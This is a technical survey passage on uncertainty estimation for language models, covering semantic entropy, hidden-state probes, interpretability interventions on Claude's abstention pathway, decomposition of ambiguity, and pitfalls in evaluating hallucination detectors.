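A semantic entropy probe misses the same errors as semantic entropy. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is low, so the probe learns to predict low uncertainty. In their survey of November 2026, Liang and colleagues argue for measuring uncertainty earlier in the computation. They distinguish four places to observe it: the changes that each part of the model makes to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities, and the meanings of the answers. Each is computed from the one before and loses some information. In the survey's example of the small model that repeats one wrong answer, the hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

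That is only one example, and the average benefit is modest. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict correctness for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Given 20 sampled answers per question, the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.871 to 0.884 on trivia. Adding token probabilities and hidden states raised the range to 0.897–0.908. On a multiple-choice exam, the gain was about 0.01 or less. But in the one model they examined more closely, hidden states helped most with confident errors, which self-ratings and repeated sampling are most likely to miss.

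Other comparisons also find small gains from hidden states. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to signals from the output raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares hidden states with an even simpler baseline, a prediction based on features of the prompt such as the subject and the category of question. Hidden states predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better overall, and 2.5 points worse among obscure questions, both within the noise. The paper's explanation is that the model's activity must contain its decision to refuse, but need not represent whether an answer is true, because that depends on facts outside the model.

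When a probe outperforms a model's answers, much of the gap can come from how the model turns its output scores into an answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether a model with 0.6 billion parameters could tell if 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did not, because a small edit had changed their meaning. The model answered "yes" every time, but a probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The difference between the scores the model gave "yes" and "no" before answering also distinguished them, with an AUROC of 0.89. The score for "yes" was always higher, but usually by more when the conclusion was valid. Accepting "yes" only above a larger margin, which the researchers set using other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's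 AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the score difference.

The output scores therefore already contained most of the "hidden" knowledge. Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness on new tasks at least as well as probes did. A probe should have to outperform simple methods like these before anyone concludes that a model has knowledge its outputs don't reveal.

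### A pathway that stops Claude from answering

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether activity affects an answer, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes. In 2025, researchers did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They broke its internal activity down into features (patterns that each respond to something recognizable) and traced which features strengthened or suppressed others.

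When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features drives this reply. They seem active by default whenever a user makes a request, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude replies "Basketball".

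The researchers then activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. Claude stopped apologizing and named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Researchers have also used such interventions to make other models invent facts about unknown subjects and refuse questions about known ones. So at least some of this activity affects whether a model abstains.

The pathway can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Several features for familiar names and known answers were weakly active, and when the researchers strongly suppressed them, Claude declined to answer. Claude also declined when asked about a less famous researcher, without any intervention. The pathway seems to respond partly to whether Claude recognizes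 the subject, which is only a rough guide to whether it knows the answer.

These experiments don't give a complete account. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions often had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model hallucinates by drawing on real associations with a subject, its hidden states largely overlap with those for correct answers, and standard detectors fail. Hallucinations without such associations form a separate cluster and are much easier to detect. A probe may therefore flag a hallucinated answer about an obscure television series but miss a plausible error about a celebrity.

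### Recognizing a bad problem and answering anyway

Some models show signs of recognizing that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied this in five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used math problems that had been made unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition or making it ambiguous. One problem is to compute (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3), with ⊗ left undefined. The researchers prompted the models to reply "I don't know" and explain why if a problem lacked information. Many of these problems are underspecified, so a clarifying question would have been a better response, but the prompt did not offer that option.

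When the models failed, they either made up the missing information and gave a definite answer, or kept reasoning until they ran out of their 10,000 tokens, often after writing that the problem might lack information. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it could abstain correctly when interrupted. The models could often also explain the flaw, although asking why a problem is unanswerable reveals that it is unanswerable.

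Liu and colleagues also trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, using 1,000 points in the reasoning on each problem. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most were right more than 80% of the time by the end. This fits the idea that the models recognize the flaw, but it doesn't show that they hide what they recognize. By the end, a model may already have written that a condition is missing, and the probe could be picking up the effect of those words.

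The more practical result comes from acting on the signal. When the probe indicated that a problem was unanswerable, the researchers' system intervened in the reasoning to encourage the model to abstain:

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems, before | After | Correct on answerable problems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
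| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 percentage points, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most about 2.5 points. Evidently, the models had failed to abstain partly because they did not act on what they had already computed. But even the best model still failed to abstain on more than a fifth of the unanswerable problems.

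*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trains one probe to detect whether a math problem is unsolvable and another to detect whether the model will say so. About 81% of the problems used to train the first probe were unsolvable, but the models called the problem unsolvable in only 23% to 46% of the responses used to train the second, depending on the model. Failing to detect the flaw and failing to report it therefore seem to need separate remedies.

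A probe can also trigger a question instead of an abstention. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a model working on math problems asks a teacher model for help when a probe predicts that it is likely to fail. The probe's Brier score improved from 0.157 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.121 for a 14-billion-parameter one. This is close to the 2016 proposal to ask only when necessary, except that the teacher is another model. If the teacher were a person, every false alarm would waste their time. The evidence on transfer also suggests that the cut-off for asking would need to be rechecked for each new kind of task.

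## Sampling several answers and measuring disagreement in meaning

A user who sees only a model's text output can still ask it the same question several times. A model that lacks a fact often spreads its probability over several answers, so repeated samples disagree. Counting different strings would exaggerate the disagreement, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) therefore introduced semantic entropy, which measures only differences in meaning.

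*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) refined the method and tested it more widely. The paper focuses on confabulations, which it defines as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets might sometimes name the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

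### The algorithm

1. The model answers the question several times, usually ten, at temperature 1.
2. A second model compares the answers and decides whether each entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. It also sees the question, because "Paris" alone doesn't state anything.
3. Answers that entail each other in both directions go into the same group.
4. The software adds up the probability of the answers in each group $c$ to get $p(c)$, and rescales these totals so that they sum to 1.
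5. It computes the entropy over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

If $H$ is above a chosen cut-off, the system flags the question or abstains. $H$ is measured in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, with a different wording each time:

| Meaning | Wordings | Share $p$ | $-p \ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
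| Canberra | "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and four more | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | "Sydney", "The capital is Sydney" and one more | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. If the software treated every wording as a separate answer, it would form ten groups with a share of 0.1 each, and the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A model that named ten different cities would have the same entropy.

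Suppose another model answers "Sydney" in ten different wordings. All ten answers fall into one group, so $p$ is 1 and the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value. Ten correct answers would also have an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover consistent errors like this, which a model can learn from misconceptions in its training text.

The table counts samples, a method that Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy and that needs only text. The other version weights each answer by its token probabilities. Suppose a model gives three answers, two of them "Canberra" with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and one "Sydney" with a weight of 0.2. Counting gives Canberra a share of two thirds, and the entropy is 0.64. Weighting raises Canberra's share to 1.4 out of 1.6, or 0.875, and the entropy falls to 0.38.

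The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every added token. At 0.9 per token, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and an eight-token answer 0.43, although the model is equally sure of each token. To calculate these weights, Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log probabilities over the tokens, so that both answers count as 0.9. They concede that this step has little theoretical justification. In their tests, semantic entropy performed about equally well with and without token probabilities, so a user who can't see them loses little.

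The grouping step seems to go wrong fairly rarely on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues used a relatively small model trained to detect entailment, and its judgments matched their own labels for 300 answers 92.7% of the time on trivia and 95.5% of the time on questions about a passage. Grouping also takes little computation compared with generating the answers, because the software compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group.

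### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The five question sets were trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, real Google searches, and school math problems. The models answered from memory, without the passages that accompany some of these questions. The researchers measured how well the score predicted whether a separate answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1, was correct.

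| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Probe trained on correctness | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's lead was consistent, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. It also has an advantage under the 2016 agenda's fourth test, which concerns new kinds of data, because it doesn't learn from labeled examples. The probe does, and it got worse when its training questions came from a different set from the test questions. But users of semantic entropy still have to choose a cut-off for each kind of question.

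Paragraphs need an extra step because a model may begin one version of a biography with the person's family and another with their career. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim. Measured by AUROC, this method beat both a version of P(True) and asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

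### Rankings in 2026

All of these models are now old, and more recent comparisons are less favorable. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on the same answers from four open models. The table shows the AUROC of some of them, averaged over eight sets of questions:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
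| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| Probability of "true", as in P(True) | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| SAPLMA, a trained probe | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a single answer are on average. It beat semantic entropy on all four models, even though it needs no extra samples. On school math, semantic entropy scored 0.51 and 0.52 for the two Llama models, which is close to guessing.

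SelfCheckGPT did better than semantic entropy on all four models using the same five samples per question, so the samples contained information that semantic entropy didn't use. This may be because SelfCheckGPT checks whether the samples support or contradict the particular answer the model gave, while semantic entropy scores only the question. In the example about Australia, the semantic entropy score is 0.90 whether the answer shown to the user is "Canberra" or "Melbourne".

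The eight sets include multiple-choice questions and questions with a passage to read, and Li and colleagues drew five samples where Farquhar and colleagues drew ten. The fall from 0.79 to about 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the method stopped working on the questions it was designed for. Liang and colleagues drew 20 samples per question and found that, on questions with free-form answers, semantic entropy captured most of the information about correctness that a trained classifier could extract from the meanings of the samples.

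*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) reports the opposite extreme in four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, so a system that withheld high-scoring answers would have tended to withhold the correct ones. The test was small, with 50 questions in each of three domains, but it suggests checking the direction of the score before relying on it with a very small model. These rankings don't establish how semantic entropy compares with other methods on frontier models.

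### How labels and answer length can flatter a detector

An AUROC for detecting wrong answers depends on how answers are judged wrong. Many studies have used ROUGE, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines a version of this method that counts an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

This rule penalizes long answers. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital city of Australia is Canberra" contains the reference, but only one of its seven words matches. Its ROUGE score is 0.25, so the rule labels this correct answer as wrong. If the rule labeled five short correct answers as correct and five long correct answers as wrong, a detector that only measured length would have an AUROC of 1, even though all ten answers are correct.

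*The Illusion of Progress* shows that this problem affects real results. Three people judged 200 answers, chosen to include many cases where ROUGE and a language model acting as judge disagreed. People agreed with only 40% of the "wrong" labels from ROUGE, against 74% of those from the language model judge. When the researchers replaced ROUGE with this judge, the AUROC of perplexity for a Mistral model on Google search questions fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Semantic entropy was the most stable detector, falling from 0.836 to 0.729, but part of its apparent success had also come from the ROUGE labels. The researchers also repeated sentences in the model's answers up to four times, which added no information but raised the measured AUROC on the same questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

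Even when the language model judge labeled the answers, wrong ones tended to be longer, perhaps because models elaborate on an error or add further errors to it. A detector that used only the average length of the sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.721 for a Llama model and 0.713 for the Mistral model. Semantic entropy did better on average, at 0.773 and 0.732, but its advantage for the Mistral model was only 0.019.

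The problem is more general than ROUGE. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues that any bias affecting both a detector's scores and the correctness labels will distort the AUROC systematically, so a larger test would not help. Language model judges could cause a similar problem if, for example, an answer's style influences both the judge's verdict and the answering model's stated confidence. Comparing a detector with answer length and checking some labels by hand are easy precautions.

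### Answers that overlap in meaning

Two answers can be compatible without meaning the same thing. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sampled answer was 1998 and two were 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in two groups and wrongly classified them as a confabulation.

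*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair based on logical graphs, in which an arrow leads from each answer to the more general answers it implies, such as from "the 1920s" to "the early 20th century". The method adds the probability of the general answer to that of the specific one, then computes the entropy over the most specific answers only. It multiplies the result by one plus the share of pairs of these answers that contradict each other.

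Suppose a model answers "the 1920s" in five samples and "the early 20th century" in five others. Semantic entropy is 0.69, but the graph combines the two groups and gives 0. If the model instead answers 1926 four times, 1929 four times and "the 1920s" twice, semantic entropy is 1.05. The graph adds the share of the vague answer to both years, which leaves them equal and gives an entropy of 0.69. Since the two years contradict each other, the software doubles this to 1.39. The repair therefore gives a lower score than semantic entropy when answers differ only in how specific they are, and a higher score when they contradict each other.

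Across four sets of questions and eight models, the graph method ranked first on average. Its AUROC was up to 7.1% higher than semantic entropy's, with the largest gains on questions whose answers are logically related. A weakness of the method is that if nine samples say "the 1920s" and one says 1926, all the probability moves to 1926 and the score is 0, even though only one sample gave that year.

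Longer answers cause a related problem. Two full sentences often differ in some detail, so nearly every sample can end up in its own group. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) point out in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that the counting version then becomes useless, because ten answers in ten separate groups always give an entropy of 2.30. Their method replaces the groups with a similarity score for each pair of answers and reports less uncertainty when the answers are more similar. It outperformed semantic entropy on question answering, summarization and translation, though they tested only single-sentence outputs.

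### Too few samples and too much cost

Ten samples can miss some of the meanings a model might produce. A meaning with a 5% probability has about a 60% chance of appearing in none of the ten. The counting version gives missing meanings a probability of zero, so it tends to underestimate the entropy.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) borrows a solution that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Many species seen only once suggest that more remain unseen. In the example about Australia, one answer in ten has a meaning that appeared only once, so the estimated coverage is 90%. A standard correction using this figure raises the entropy from 0.90 to about 1.06.

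McCabe and colleagues combine this idea with a measure of how similar the answers are. They treated the entropy from 100 samples as the true value and tried to estimate it from ten. On biomedical questions, their method had a mean squared error of 0.69 to 0.83, depending on the model, compared with 1.64 to 2.04 for the usual counting method. The estimated number of meanings on its own detected wrong answers well, about as well as or better than many scores that are more complicated.

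More samples would also reduce the error, but even ten extra answers per question take too much computation for many uses. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) instead varies the number of samples per question. Its Bayesian method starts with a prior over how a model's probability may be spread across meanings and updates it after each answer. Sampling stops when the estimate of the entropy is precise enough, so easy questions need fewer answers than hard ones.

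Using answer probabilities reduces the number of samples needed. If the first answer has a probability of 95%, that single sample is enough to show that all other meanings together have at most 5%. On average, the method needed 59% of the usual number of samples to reach the same AUROC. Once trained, semantic entropy probes avoid repeated sampling altogether, but they require access to hidden states.

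### Confident errors that repeat

None of these repairs helps when a model gives the same wrong answer, "Sydney", ten times. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that in some of their data, nearly half of the answers on which all the samples agreed were wrong. Relying on unanimous agreement therefore cannot pass the agenda's third test, which allows no serious mistakes.

Their fix uses the raw scores that a model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities. The conversion keeps the differences between scores but discards their overall size. With two possible tokens, scores of 12 and 8 give the same probabilities as scores of 4 and 0, about 98% and 2%. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall size matters because raw scores tend to be higher on inputs that resemble the training data. Semantic energy groups the answers by meaning as before, but then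 averages the raw scores of the tokens in a group and reverses the sign, so a lower energy means a more reliable answer.

The tests covered two models on trivia questions in English and Chinese. When all samples agreed, semantic entropy was always 0, so its AUROC was 0.5, which is chance. Semantic energy reached 0.59 to 0.67 on those questions. Over all questions, its AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than that of semantic entropy. Raw scores therefore give a weak warning of repeated errors, but a method that uses them can no longer work from text alone.

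### Samples compared with a KWIK learner's rules

Semantic entropy and the KWIK learner both treat disagreement as a reason not to answer, but agreement is weaker evidence for semantic entropy. The KWIK learner assumes that the true rule is on its list of candidates, so an answer that all the rules agree on must be right. Semantic entropy's ten samples come from one model, and the truth may not be among the answers that model is likely to give. A model that answers "Sydney" ten times is wrong in the same way as the tank classifier without the make rule, whose light, trees and gun rules all agreed on the wrong label.

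A single language model is closer to one rule than to a list of rules. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) divides the total uncertainty about meaning into two parts. The first is the spread of answers from a given model, which semantic entropy measures. The second comes from not knowing which model is right, and it corresponds to inductive ambiguity. This second part is very hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters, but semantic entropy can pick up some of it indirectly, since a model trained on sparse or conflicting text may well give conflicting answers.

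Comparing several independently trained models would be closer to the KWIK approach. Kuhn and colleagues expected this to work better than sampling from one model, but noted that training them is often too expensive. It would still not restore the guarantee. Ten networks trained on the same tank pictures could all learn to sort them by brightness, so their agreement would not show that they had learned to recognize tanks.

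The KWIK learner also asks fewer questions over time, because each label it receives eliminates at least one rule. But when a person answers a question flagged by semantic entropy, the language model doesn't change. Unless the system stores the reply and uses it later, the same question will produce the same disagreement when it is asked again, so there is no limit on the number of requests for help. Answers can also disagree because a question has several readings. Both problems matter for the agenda's second test, asking only when needed.

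## Telling missing knowledge from an unclear question

When a model's sampled answers disagree, the system has to find out why before choosing between searching and asking the user. If it searches when the question has several readings, it may find a good answer to a question the user didn't mean. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, note that retrieval or further training can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but aleatoric uncertainty typically remains.

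### Splitting the entropy

Semantic entropy gives one number for both problems. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, split that number in two by changing the question:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might be "This country refers to the US."
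2. The answering model answers each clarified version ten times, and the software groups the answers by meaning.
3. The software averages the answer probabilities over all the clarifications and computes the entropy of the result. This is the total uncertainty.
4. It also computes the entropy for each clarification separately and averages these values. Subtracting this average from the total leaves the disagreement between readings.

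If $X$ is the question, $C$ the clarification and $Y$ the answer, the split is

$$H(Y \mid X) = I(Y; C \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_{C}\big[H(Y \mid X, C)\big]$$

The mutual information $I(Y;C \mid X)$ is how much knowing the intended reading would reduce uncertainty about the answer. The other term is the average uncertainty that would remain.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Suppose both readings are equally likely and the model is sure of each answer. For comparison, suppose the model splits its probability evenly between two stations on the question about which station first showed *To Serve and Protect*.

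| Case | Total | Between readings | Within readings | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake, model sure about both films | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | Ask which film |
| Television station, split between two | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | Look it up |
| Snake, model sure about 1967 but split between two actresses for 2016 | 1.04 | 0.69 | 0.35 | Ask, then look it up if the user means 2016 |

The split distinguishes the snake question in the top row from the station question, which semantic entropy can't do because both have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In the bottom row, the three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the total entropy is 1.04 nats. The doubt within readings is 0.35 nats, the average of 0 for the 1967 film and 0.69 for the 2016 one.

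Hou and colleagues reverse the standard formula, which counts disagreement between separately trained models as epistemic uncertainty and the average uncertainty within each model as aleatoric. They keep the model fixed and vary the input, so disagreement among its outputs reflects the wording of the question.

They are cautious about calling the remaining doubt epistemic. This doubt reflects missing knowledge only if unclear wording is the sole reason a question has more than one right answer. A request to name one renewable energy source is clear, but a model with the relevant knowledge may still spread its answers over solar, wind and hydropower. All of that entropy would count as doubt within a single reading of the question, so the system would search for a fact the model already has. Like semantic entropy, the split can't detect errors that a model repeats consistently.

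### Finding the possible readings

Researchers test the split on AmbigQA, a set of real Google questions that annotators have marked as ambiguous or not. The table gives the AUROC for telling the two groups apart on samples of 200 questions. The top row comes from Hou and colleagues, and the others come from *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025).

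| Answering model | Semantic entropy | Disagreement between readings | Spectral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.549 | 0.717 | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 0.533 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.461 | 0.595 | 0.604 |

Walha and colleagues' spectral version also compares answers across clarifications, but it measures how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into separate groups. Both methods beat semantic entropy, but neither is accurate enough to decide reliably when to interrupt a user. Both also require a lot of computation. Walha and colleagues allowed up to ten clarifications with ten answers each, or up to 100 answers to a single question.

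The clarifications seem to be the weak point. When Hou and colleagues replaced GPT-4's clarifications with those of AmbigQA's annotators, the AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.898. A deployed system would not have the annotators' clarifications, so 0.898 is a ceiling. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia articles. On a set of instructions with more obvious gaps, the AUROC with model-written clarifications was 0.813.

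Poor clarifications can make a question seem more ambiguous than it is. Tang and colleagues require each clarification to have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. If the user asked who voiced the snake, "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" meets the first requirement but not the second. Including it would raise the measured disagreement even though the user's question was no less clear.

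A model can't list interpretations that are missing from its knowledge. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question allows, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a given model can produce. In their tests, larger models could produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of producing all of them.

The CircleClar method estimates which answers a model has available. The model first lists all plausible answers several times. For each candidate, it writes a clarified question that should lead to that answer, then answers it repeatedly. The software keeps the candidate only if it is the most frequent reply and comes up often enough. The number of remaining answers suggests whether the model should abstain (none), answer (one) or ask for clarification (several). CircleClar recovered the set of available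 answers better than the alternatives in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

However, a system that bases the decision on model ambiguity can miss readings the model doesn't know. A model that knows only the 2016 film will answer "Scarlett Johansson" without asking which film the user means, and a user who meant the 1967 film gets a wrong answer with no warning. The system then fails the agenda's first test, which is to notice undecided cases. An answer that a model consistently gets wrong can also pass the circular check.

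### When disagreement does track missing knowledge

Semantic entropy often predicts errors well on trivia, where questions usually have one right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why, and show that the explanation no longer holds when a question has several. They compare the model's probabilities $p$ over different meanings with a true distribution $p^*$, and divide the total uncertainty as follows:

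$$\text{total} = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ is the aleatoric part. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, is the epistemic part. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, insulin, so $H(p^*)$ is 0 and the epistemic part is $-\ln p(\text{insulin})$.

Under this assumption, high entropy always means the model is missing knowledge. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers assigns at most 50% to the correct one, so its epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.69 nats, whichever answer is right.

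Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on how good the model is on average. Suppose a cut-off ensures that the top answer has a probability of at least 99%, and half of all questions fall below the cut-off. Suppose also that the model's average loss, meaning the average of $-\ln p$ for the correct answer, is 0.46. A question with a confident wrong answer contributes at least $-\ln 0.01$, or 4.6, to that average, so such questions can't be common. The theorem gives

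$$1 - \frac{0.46}{4.6 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

The system therefore answers at least 80% of the low-entropy questions confidently and correctly. It could be confidently wrong on the other 20%, so the theorem doesn't rule out serious mistakes even when each question has one right answer.

Neither guarantee holds if a question can have several right answers. The answer to "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" could be metformin, a sulfonylurea or a DPP-4 inhibitor, with different probabilities. A model that splits its answers evenly between two drugs has an epistemic uncertainty of 0 if that split matches the true distribution. If only one of the drugs were right, the same split would mean an uncertainty of 0.69. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the model's answer probabilities can distinguish these cases.

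Input clarification ensembling gets around this result for unclear wording because it uses the answers to additional questions. But Tomov and colleagues mainly study clear questions with several right answers, which no clarification would reduce to one.

### Putting another answer in the prompt

Iterative prompting, which Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, gathers extra information in a different way. It is meant to work even when a question has several right answers. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it as a measure of how sensitive a model is to earlier answers:

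1. The model answers the question.
2. The software adds this answer to the prompt and asks the same question again.
3. After repeating this many times, the software compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the answers were independent.

The reasoning is that a model which knows several right answers should keep roughly the same probabilities when one of them appears in the prompt. A model that is guessing is more likely to follow the prompt. The score for two rounds is the mutual information between the first answer $y_1$ and the second answer $y_2$:

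$$\sum_{y_1, y_2} p(y_1, y_2)\,\ln\frac{p(y_1, y_2)}{p(y_1)\,p(y_2)}$$

Suppose a model gives answers A and B half the time each. If the second answer doesn't depend on the first, each of the four pairs has a probability of 25% and the score is 0. If the model always repeats the first answer, which is in the prompt, only the pairs AA and BB occur and the score is 0.69. If it repeats the first answer 90% of the time, the score is 0.37. The ordinary entropy is 0.69 in all three cases, so the method can in principle separate known alternatives from guesses.

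The weakness is the assumption about how models respond to prompts. Tomov and colleagues consider it unrealistic, citing research on what models do when the prompt conflicts with their knowledge. A model may repeat a wrong answer because it is in the prompt, even if the model would have answered correctly otherwise. It may also avoid repeating a correct answer because a second request suggests that the user wants a different one. Either reaction would raise the score even when the model knows the answer.

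### Results on questions with several right answers

To test these methods, Tomov and colleagues needed the true probability of each answer when a question has several. They estimated these probabilities from how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia, using a second model to check that the passages stated the fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 67% and 33%. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

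The table shows how well each score ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty in six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. As with AUROC, a value of 0.5 means chance performance. There were two ensembles of three different models each, one using the base versions and one using the instruction-tuned versions.

| Method | Trivia, one answer | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
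| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe on the question | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the results as "near-random", which fits the MAQA column better than the AmbigQA column, where semantic entropy reached 0.67. Iterative prompting did no better than semantic entropy, although it was designed for this problem. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, several scores were even reversed, with higher entropy accompanying lower epistemic uncertainty.

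Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion in the original *MAQA* study. They collected 2,042 clear questions with several right answers, such as who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*, and found that entropy and agreement between responses still helped to predict whether a model's answers were correct. With a Mistral model, the AUROC of entropy on general-knowledge questions was 0.690 for single-answer questions and 0.687 for multi-answer ones. With a Qwen model, it fell from 0.718 to 0.644. Entropy did much worse on multi-answer commonsense questions, with an AUROC of about 0.54 for both models.

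These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies required different outputs. Yang and colleagues had the model list all the answers in one response and measured entropy at the first token of each answer. Simon Cowell, Piers Morgan and Amanda Holden can all appear in the same list, so one correct answer doesn't have to displace another. Tomov and colleagues asked for only one answer, so the correct answers had to share the probability.

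The studies also measured success differently. Yang and colleagues scored the share of listed answers that were correct, whereas Tomov and colleagues scored how closely the model matched the frequencies in Wikipedia. Suppose one model answers the *Frozen* question with "Elsa" 67% of the time and "Anna" 33%, while another answers "Elsa" 95% of the time and "Anna" 5%. The first model has an entropy of 0.63 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0, while the second has an entropy of 0.20 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.39. Ranking them by entropy would therefore reverse their order of epistemic uncertainty, even though both models always answer correctly.

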